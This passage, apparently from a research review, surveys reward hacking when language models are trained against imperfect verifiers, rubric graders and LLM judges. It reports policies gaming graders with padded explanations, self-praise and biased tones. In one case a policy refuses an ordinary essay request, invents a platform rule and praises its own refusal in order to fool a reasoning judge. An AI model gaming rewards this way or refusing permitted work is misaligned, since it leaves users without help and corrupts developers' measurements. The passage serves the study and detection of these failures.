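They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated a strong reward model's scores as the true reward. One training scorer ranked responses exactly as the true reward did, but its scores were deliberately compressed into a narrower range. Training with it improved the true reward much more slowly than training with ordinary reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's own responses correctly. In the first two passes through the data, training with one imperfect model worked better than training with the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance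 and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed scorer, so it doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, the imperfect models stopped helping sooner and were more prone to reward hacking.

The theorem describes policy gradients without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division would restore the spread in the first scorer's group, but the difficulty remains under GRPO when a group's scores are all equal. For example, if a policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a flawless checker rejects all eight attempts in 92 percent of groups.

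Variance matters differently for selection because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. A scorer that ranks every pair correctly is optimal there, however close together its scores are. Ranking accuracy is therefore a better criterion for choosing a scorer for selection than for training. The choice of test prompts matters too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on prompts from the training set was a much better guide to which reward model would train the better policy than accuracy on a public benchmark.

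### One rule-based checker for training and benchmark

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, and a policy can usually keep its correct answers from being rejected by writing them more plainly. This makes rule-based checkers safer rewards than most models. But when the same checker also grades the benchmark, the reported gain includes any points the policy gained by learning the format the checker accepts.

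Suppose a policy gets 60 percent of problems right throughout training. At first, it ends a fifth of its right answers with a full stop that the checker doesn't accept, so its benchmark score is 48 percent. Training removes the full stops, and the score rises to 60 percent, although the policy hasn't learned any mathematics. A checker that ignores full stops would have given a score of 60 percent both times.

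The full stop is a real case. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, for example by adding a space, a line break or a final full stop. Any rejection is then certainly an error. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting that it is meant to handle:

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|
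| String rules from DeepSeekMath | 95.2 |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3 |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9 |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8 |

The last two rows are the same program with different settings, and their results differed on 49.9 percent of the answers. Huang and colleagues also use Math-Verify as the rule-based checker in their hybrid. With its default settings, 93 percent of its errors involved spaces and punctuation, which are much easier to fix than errors in reading mathematical notation. Real solutions don't contain these variations in equal numbers, so the percentages are not error rates on any benchmark. But they show that two developers can use the same benchmark and checker and still get different scores for the same solutions.

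Xin also found that the cascade accepts some wrong answers. It allows numbers to differ from the reference by up to one part in 10,000, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Training with this checker would not penalize such answers, and a benchmark graded by it would count them as right. Xin ran no training, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

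A second checker with different rules would expose both problems and add little expense, since rule-based checkers run on ordinary processors. Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers name the training and evaluation checkers separately and give their versions and settings. They also ask developers to report error rates on the policy's own solutions at the start and end of training.

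## Rubric graders checked against an outside panel of judges

Many questions have no final answer to compare with a key. Someone who asks what to do about a swollen ankle needs a response that is accurate, complete and easy to follow, and many different responses could meet that need. For such questions, developers write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria specific to one prompt, and have a language model check a response against each criterion. Benchmark designers used rubrics first, and developers then began using the scores as training rewards.

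Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) deliberately used separate graders for training and evaluation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One model graded the policy's responses during training. Three frontier models from different companies graded responses to the same test prompts, and their verdicts were used only for evaluation.

### From a rubric to a reward

For each criterion $k$, the grader outputs $g_k=1$ if it judges that the criterion holds and $g_k=0$ otherwise. The weight $w_k$ is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The reward is

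$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. If "tells the user to run on the injured ankle" has a weight of −5, a response that gives no such advice earns those 5 points. The rubrics in this experiment had only positive weights.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they ran training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong grader, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, they compared each grader with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's responses. The table gives percentages of all criteria.

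| Training grader | Subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

The training grader and the panel used the same instructions and rubrics, so any gap between their scores for a response comes from the graders themselves. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run, which is one reason developers keep using graders like it.

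### How much of the new credit is wrong

To separate better responses from grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned to get credit for. They tested it on 300 prompts every 25 training steps. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training grader accepts it at one checkpoint after rejecting it at the checkpoint before. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject:

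$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, $J_k$ is 1 if all three judges reject it, and the sums cover every criterion of every test prompt.

An invented rubric for the ankle question shows the calculation:

| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, earlier | Training grader, later | Panel judges who accept it, later |
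|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises resting the ankle | 6 | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Uses plain language | 4 | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Names three signs that call for a doctor | 4 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Recommends ice and says how long to apply it | 4 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Explains why to raise the leg | 2 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |

The training reward doubles from 0.5 to 1. The panel credits a criterion only if all three judges accept it, so its score for the later response is 14/20, or 0.7. The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and the judges unanimously reject the one about ice, which has a weight of 4. The exploitation rate is therefore 4/10, or 40 percent. The judges split on the last criterion, which lowers the panel's score but doesn't count as exploitation. Counting it would raise the rate to 60 percent.

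Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Late in the medical run, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was not recognized by any panel judge. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

GPT-4o-mini's error rate before training was a poor predictor of this. It had wrongly credited 10.3 percent of the medical criteria, but 39 percent of the first new credits were wrong. The lower figure covers all criteria, including many that the policy plainly failed. New credits come from criteria that the grader has only just started counting as met, and doubtful cases are probably much more common among these.

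Training with the weak grader raised the panel's score for the medical policy from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, but the score slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 points. However, each configuration had only one training run, and the confidence intervals cover variation among test prompts but not among runs.

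The exploitation rate is harder to interpret late in training. If the grader credits a criterion, rejects it and then credits it again, the criterion counts as newly credited both times. Once a policy has stopped improving, much of its new credit may come from such reversals, and the rate then reflects borderline cases more than what the policy is learning.

An outside benchmark supports the main finding. HealthBench is a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics. The researchers tested the medical policies on 1,000 of its prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

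| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19 percent of its gain, as calculated from the paper's scores (the paper reports 25 percent). The policy trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

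### Three kinds of grading error

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit for a criterion and every judge on the panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

In 36.0 percent of the cases, the grader accepted part of a compound criterion, as it would if it credited a response that recommends ice but gives no duration. In 34.6 percent, it credited the response with something it hadn't stated, such as the reason for raising the leg. In the other 29.4 percent, it matched the topic instead of the precise claim. For example, "See a doctor if it gets worse" is about warning signs but doesn't name three of them.

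GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policies seem to have found more cases of the same kinds of error rather than new kinds. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme version called *vacuous credit*, in which a judge gives a high score for a criterion even though the response lacks the required content altogether. In that study too, the training reward rose while stronger judges found that the responses satisfied less of the rubric.

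### A stopping signal without a judge

Having three frontier models check every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. They found one in the policy's own probabilities.

They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten responses to each test prompt. They then computed how probable the policy considers each response $o$ with the rubric in view and without it. If $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token in the two cases, the *self-internalization gap* is

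$$\Delta=\text{average of }\left[\,\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\,\right].$$

If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.6 with the rubric and 0.3 without it, the gap is $\log(0.3/0.6)$, or about −0.69. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak graders, the gap peaked mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward kept rising almost to the last checkpoint. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 percent of the panel score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping at the training reward's peak. The difference is small because the panel's score mostly levelled off instead of collapsing.

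The signal works only if responses written with the rubric in the instructions stay good, and they did. With the medical rubric in its instructions, even the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score that training with the weak grader achieved without the rubric. But the gap measures how closely the policy approaches responses that follow the rubric, so it can't detect harm that the rubric doesn't mention.

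### A better grader with the same omissions

In the ankle example, a response could meet all five criteria but also recommend applying heat immediately, which is bad advice for a fresh sprain. Two flawless graders from different companies would still give it a score of 1, because no criterion covers false or harmful advice.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this problem with the medical policy trained under the strong grader. They had the three panel models compare this policy's responses with the untrained policy's, once with the rubric and once without. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On 432 prompts, neither comparison ended in a tie, and on 304 of these the judges chose the trained policy when they had the rubric and the untrained one when they didn't.

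The judges without a rubric also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, had 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content had 8.6 percent. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or beside the point. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6 to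 49.6 percent. The responses became nearly three times as long.

Even in the comparison without a rubric, the judges had instructions to rate five qualities, pay special attention to false statements, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical questions, but they count against the kind of response that training had produced. The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, so a longer response gets a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is false. As the policy satisfied more criteria for including content, its responses contained more false claims, but the share of false claims stayed about the same. The results show that the same three judges can reverse their verdict when the criteria change. Because the judges are all language models, their preferences don't establish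 what patients or doctors would choose.

A better grader still helped. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. These figures come from GPT-5.4 alone. On HealthBench prompts, whose rubrics give 22.5 percent of the weight to avoiding faults, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained policy on only 57 percent of prompts without a tie. This fits the explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. They suggest testing the explanation by changing the weights or adding criteria that penalize specific faults.

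Gupta and Joshi draw the same distinction between a grader's errors and a rubric's, and point out that a better judge fixes only the grader's errors. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which examines medical benchmarks, treats a missing criterion as a fault of the whole rubric, because the grader then has nowhere to mark the requirement. A separate evaluation scorer that uses the training rubric will therefore miss whatever that rubric leaves out.

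### Changing the rubric

Adding a criterion with a negative weight may not fix the problem, because a policy can offset the deduction by earning points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead groups criteria into dimensions and gives each dimension a *failure clause*, such as delaying urgent care. A dimension earns no points if its clause applies, whatever else the response contains. Points from other dimensions can still make up for the loss, and someone has to anticipate each failure. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair such defects before training starts.

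*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly omits some criteria from the reward at each training step, without changing the criteria themselves. The grader scores all attempts at a prompt on the same subset, so GRPO can still compare them. Omitting criteria makes it harder for the policy to rely on one superficial trick, such as opening every response with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organized".

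Their experiment also uses separate judges, GPT-4o-mini for training and the stricter Claude Sonnet 4.6 for evaluation, and it evaluates the policy on different benchmarks from the training data. Without dropout, the evaluation judge's score on hard HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the evaluation judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

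Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge couldn't make one curve fall as the other rises, because it would shift a whole curve up or down. They acknowledge that a judge whose errors change with the policy could. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stricter judge's late-training average from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine. Scores still fell after their peak, but more slowly.

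### How many opinions a panel provides

Mahmoud and colleagues chose judges from three companies to depend less on any one model's errors. They describe the exploitation rate as a lower bound because a credit counts as wrong only when all three judges reject it. The rate is a lower bound only if the judges seldom make the same mistake.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Gupta and Joshi cite, tested nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the earlier formula for averaging correlated judges, the nine are worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy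 would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and GPT-4o and Gemini (0.52). At these correlations, a panel of these three models is worth only 1.4 independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues used newer models from the same companies on a different task, so 1.4 is only a rough guide to their panel. The study covers classification and preference tasks, and cautions that correlations may differ for open-ended responses.

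*SynthAVE* (2026) reports better results for panels. Its 21 judge configurations, which label products for online shops, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat every individual judge, whereas in the sentence test the best individual judge matched or beat the panel. Judges' families also mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation between judges averaged 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

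Mahmoud and colleagues compared their own judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passed and failed criteria. The individual judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and their unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. Requiring unanimity therefore brought the panel no closer to the experts. We would expect this if the judges share many errors, but disagreement among the experts could also limit the score.

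In the same check, the strong training grader did as well as the panel members, scoring 80.2 and 80.1, while the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5. The two graders differed by four to six points in agreement with experts, and training with them went very differently. Mahmoud and colleagues say they can't rule out errors shared by the panel and the training graders.

### The held-out judge that the policy fooled

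The other study that Gupta and Joshi cite, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), shows how badly a held-out judge can fail. The researchers repeated the gold-model design with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, trained policies against those smaller judges, and then had the gold judge evaluate the results.

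Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. As policies trained against these judges, their training reward rose and their gold score fell, whatever the judge's size. Giving one such judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge but didn't prevent the reward hacking.

Other judges reasoned before scoring, and training against them appeared to succeed. The policies received nearly the maximum score from their training judge, and their gold scores also rose, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps. The usual warning sign, disagreement between the two scores, was absent.

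The researchers found the problem by reading the responses. Asked for an essay on personal habits, a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that platform rules forbade it. It then wrote an end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal, and invented a rule banning what the user had asked for. It did this consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to describe the trick, but the responses still fooled it.

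The trick also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with another model's. On creative writing, this small policy scored 89.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. Policies trained from two Qwen models scored much lower there.

The gold judge was held out from policy training, but it was not independent of the training judges, because they had learned from its scores and its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the gold scores alone, ordinary hacking returned and the policy's gold scores stayed low. The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally often either way (85.9 and 85.1), so the agreement rate would not have distinguished the two cases. A likely explanation is that the training judges copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, and the policy then learned to exploit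 both judges at once.

This explanation doesn't apply to GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have noticed.

The strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment was also GPT-OSS-120B. Their runs ended after about 475 steps, fewer than Liu and colleagues' policies took to find the trick. The settings differ in many ways, including the use of a rubric and a KL penalty, but a flat exploitation rate over 475 steps doesn't show that the grader would withstand longer training.

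### Planting a bias and looking for it

In these experiments, nobody knows exactly which errors the judges make. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding an error of their own. In their test bed, CHERRL, one judge grades the response against the rubric, and another checks only for a chosen feature. The training reward is

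$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus instead of the task.

They planted four biases, one at a time, in the HealthBench dataset and in VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The biases favoured particular words, a polite or blessing tone, a rigid format, and self-praise. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B did all the judging. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. The policy never exploited the format bias on HealthBench or the tone bias on VerInstruct, perhaps because it rarely produced those features there.

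Hacking began at very different times, which the researchers traced to how the feature was related to good work early in training. They measured this relationship with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value of 1 means no association.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
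|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that seldom appeared in successful responses took much longer to become common. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task reinforces features that accompany good work and discourages those that don't. Six runs is a small sample, but the delay matters to developers because self-praise looked harmless for more than 450 steps before it became widespread.

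Once hacking began, the share of responses using the shortcut usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The format bias spread more slowly, and when the researchers asked the policy to use that format, it did so only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the hacked policies from VerInstruct scored between 23.7 and 27.3 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for a policy trained without a planted bias. Their Arena-Hard scores stayed close to that policy's, possibly because the benchmark's judge rewards the same features.

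With the test bed, the researchers can also grade a detector. They built an auditing agent, a language model with tools for reading and analyzing training logs. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not to the separate parts of the reward or the planted bias. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and narrows down when the shortcut began.

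The agent flagged all six hacked runs. Its estimates of the step at which hacking began were off by 120 steps in total, an average of 20 per run. General coding agents given the same logs also flagged all six, but their estimates were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. A simpler monitor, which examined sampled checkpoints one at a time, missed three of the six, and showing it the scores didn't help. A polite closing line or a claim of having followed the instructions looks harmless in a single response, so the detector has to check whether it now appears in every response.

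Wang and colleagues tested the agent on only one small policy, with one planted bias per run. The agent reports hacking but doesn't correct it. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the results don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The judge that they treat as clean is also an ordinary language model with its own biases, and the recorded bonus can reveal exploitation of the planted bias only.

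## Training against scorers of known error: an exact process reward

Wang, Hao and colleagues knew which bias they had planted in CHERRL, but the judge that graded the real task was a language model with unknown errors. Egashira and colleagues had an exact checker, but it checked only the final sum, not the working. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a program can compute how good the stated reasons are. They trained a small model against scorers with known defects and recorded the exact score of every explanation it wrote during training.

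### Reasons that a program can check

The task comes from computer security. When a software agent asks to send an email or read a file, a list of rules determines whether the request is allowed or blocked. Such a list is usually called an access policy, but Arunkumar and colleagues call it a *gate*, which avoids confusion with the language model, since reinforcement learning also calls the model being trained a policy.

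Suppose a gate has one rule: block the request if the user is an intern and the message contains credentials. An intern tries to email a password, and the gate blocks the request. The policy receives the request, the rule and the decision in its prompt, and has to explain the decision in two to four sentences. A good explanation names the user's role and the credentials. It leaves out the email tool and the recipient's domain, because changing them would not change the decision.

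In the experiment, a request has ten features with a few possible values each, which makes 124,416 possible requests. A program computes the gate's decision for each one. To test whether a set of features explains a decision, the program holds those features fixed and checks every combination of the others. If the decision never changes, the set is *sufficient*. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. In the example, this reason consists of the role and the credentials. A request can have more than one minimal sufficient reason. If an engineer sends a message without credentials, the role alone guarantees approval, and so does the absence of credentials.

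The precision $P$ of an explanation is the share of its cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. The recall $R$ is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, taking the best-covered one if there are several. The exact reward is

$$r^*=\frac{2PR}{P+R}-\text{penalties},$$

where the penalties are for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

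The table applies this to four possible explanations of the intern's blocked request, assuming a user can have one of four roles. The last two columns show two of the defective scorers.

| Features cited | Precision | Recall | Exact reward | Sufficiency score | Decision-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and credentials | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Role | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All ten features | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
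| Tool and domain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |

The reward is exact only in a limited sense. A keyword program identifies the features an explanation cites, and the reward ignores what the explanation says about them. One logged explanation of a blocked request earned 0.60 for the features it named, even though it claimed that the gateway "defaults to allowing" such requests. The reward also checks explanations against the gate's reasons, not against the computation inside the policy that wrote them.

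### Seven defective scorers

Each defective scorer changes one part of the exact reward:

- The *decision-only* scorer checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- The *sufficiency* scorer holds the cited features fixed and measures how often the decision stays the same. Citing irrelevant features costs nothing.
- The *recall-only* scorer leaves out precision, so it doesn't penalize irrelevant features either.
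- The *noisy* scorer randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited, with a probability of 5, 15 or 30 percent.
- The *coarse* scorer treats related features as one, such as the three that describe sensitive content.
- The *outdated* scorer is missing one of the gate's rules.
- The *language model judge*, a Claude Haiku model, replaces the keyword program that lists the cited features.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured each scorer's *selection error*, the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher. Ties count as half an error:

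$$s=\Pr[\text{worse one scores higher}]+\tfrac12\Pr[\text{tie}].$$

A perfect ranking has a selection error of 0, and a coin flip has 0.5. The four explanations in the example form six pairs. The sufficiency scorer ranks one pair wrongly (it puts all ten features above the role alone) and ties another, so its selection error is 1.5/6, or 0.25. The decision-only scorer ties every pair, so its selection error is 0.5.

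The researchers made this measurement without a trained policy, using explanations generated from templates for 60 requests. Some explanations cited exactly the right features, while others cited half of the right features, all ten features, no features or only irrelevant ones. Some also stated the wrong decision. The researchers also recorded whether each scorer scored these texts above or below the exact reward on average.

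### Four outcomes of training

The policy was Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.731 on the exact reward after some supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained it for 150 steps against one scorer at a time, with eight explanations per request and group-relative advantages, as in GRPO. They evaluated each trained policy with the exact reward on 96 requests to four gates that they had kept out of training. Where the table has two figures, they come from two random seeds.

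| Training scorer | Selection error | Average over- or underestimate | Steps without a signal | Exact reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Decision-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
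| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency and recall-only scorers led to reward hacking. By the end of the first sufficiency run, the sufficiency score on the held-out gates was 0.940, but the exact reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, and the average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, and it scored 1.00 for sufficiency and 0.55 on the exact reward. The explanations became slightly shorter as the padding increased, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed it.

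The policy almost stopped learning with the decision-only scorer. The prompt already contains the decision, so nearly every explanation stated it correctly and earned the full reward. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight attempts had the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from in those steps. The exact reward ended at 0.714, within measurement error of its starting value.

Noise weakened learning without producing a recognizable exploit. At 5 percent noise, the policy improved almost as much as it did with the exact reward, but at 15 percent it ended below its starting level. Plesner and colleagues found little loss at similar rates on programming tasks, but the rates aren't comparable, because when each of ten features has a 15 percent chance of being changed, about 80 percent of explanations have at least one change. The training procedure also mattered. With a higher learning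 rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of each update, the policy's score on the exact reward collapsed to 0.083 at 15 percent noise, and one run trained with the exact scorer also collapsed.

The coarse scorer, the outdated scorer and the language model judge did little or no harm. The outdated scorer's result is the most surprising, because deleting a single rule can change the gate's decision on up to 10 percent of all possible requests. During training, its scores were more than 0.3 below the exact reward. But if a scorer lowers the score of every attempt at a request by the same amount, the advantages don't change, because they depend only on differences within the group. A scorer that is wrong about the level of quality is therefore useless for reporting how good the policy is, but it can still train the policy well if it ranks the attempts correctly.

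The result for the language model judge applies to a narrow task. The judge only listed the features that an explanation cited, and a program computed the score from that list. A judge that rates the whole explanation has many more opportunities to make mistakes. The result also comes from one run.

### Why overestimates can do more damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define a run's *damage* as the average final exact reward of the two runs with the exact scorer, minus that of the run in question. They fitted the formula

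$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps that had a training signal. The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for scorers that overestimate quality and 0.77 for scorers that underestimate it. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives $1.81\times0.209\times0.547=0.207$, and the measured damage was 0.204. It fits the decision-only run badly, predicting less than half of the damage.

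They attribute the difference to whether the policy can exploit the error. When the scorer overrates some text, training makes that text more common, so the error affects more of the policy's output. Underrating good text wastes part of the training signal but gives the policy nothing to exploit.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the first half of this explanation for a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. Let $v_C$, $v_E$ and $v_R$ be the directions in which to change the policy's parameters to make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely. In an idealized model of training with very small steps,

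$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=p(1-p)\Big[(v_E-v_C)\cdot(v_C-v_R)+q\,\lVert v_E-v_C\rVert^2\Big].$$

The second term in the brackets is never negative, and it grows with $q$, so training pushes harder toward accepted errors when there are more of them. The first term can be positive or negative. It is negative when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour correct responses over accepted errors. In that case, it can outweigh the second term and make accepted errors rarer.

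The original experiment supports the asymmetry less strongly than the coefficients suggest. The sufficiency scorer and the 15 percent noisy scorer had similar selection errors and did similar damage: 0.204 and 0.232 for sufficiency, 0.193 and 0.223 for noise. The formula's larger coefficient reflects the fact that the sufficiency runs did this damage with fewer useful steps. The asymmetry disappears when the same data are fitted without $u$, which gives coefficients of 0.60 for overestimates and 0.76 for underestimates.

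The scorers' errors also differ in whether they are random or systematic. The underestimating scorers that did substantial damage all made random errors, while the overestimating scorers made systematic ones. Egashira and colleagues varied the direction of errors and whether they were systematic separately in arithmetic experiments, and the worst results came from systematic errors in the policy's favour.

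Many scorers err by accepting wrong responses. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured the share of wrong responses that three kinds of verifier reject. Public tests for programs rejected 82 to 91 percent, and rule checks on logic puzzles rejected 35 to 56 percent. A language model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems rejected only 9 to 13 percent, although its rejections were nearly always right. The paper recommends treating a rejection as evidence of an error but an acceptance only as a failure to find one.

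### What a second implementation confirmed

Arunkumar and colleagues then rewrote the training code for different software and hardware and tried eight configurations with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. They recorded their predictions before the runs. The sufficiency scorer did damage in all ten runs, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. In every run, the policy also cited more features than in the run with the exact scorer.

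These runs support the asymmetry more directly. In the configuration closest to the original, the sufficiency scorer caused damage of 0.083 and 0.093 with two seeds, and the recall-only scorer caused damage of 0.122 in one run. The 15 percent noisy scorer had about the same selection error but caused damage of only 0.018 and 0.012. The fitted coefficient was 3.2 times as large for overestimates as for underestimates, but the 95 percent interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

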